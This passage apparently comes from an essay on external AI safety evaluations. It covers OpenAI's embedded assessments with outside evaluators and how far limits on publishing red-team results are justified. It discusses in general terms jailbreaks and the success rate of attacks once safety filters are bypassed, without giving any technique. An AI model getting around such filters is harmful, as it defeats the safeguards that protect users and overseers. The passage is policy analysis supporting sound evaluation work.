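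OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Giving evaluators access like an employee's could be enough for a full layer-by-layer test, but only if they choose to run one and the company supplies the comparison model. At OpenAI, the test would also have to fall within the agreed scope. The limits on publication are partly justified, because explaining a working jailbreak would help attackers and a short delay gives the company time to fix it. The success rate with the filters off is also sensitive, because attackers could learn from it how much they would gain by getting around the filters, but readers need it to judge the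 reasoning. A company can withhold the attack and still let evaluators publish that rate.
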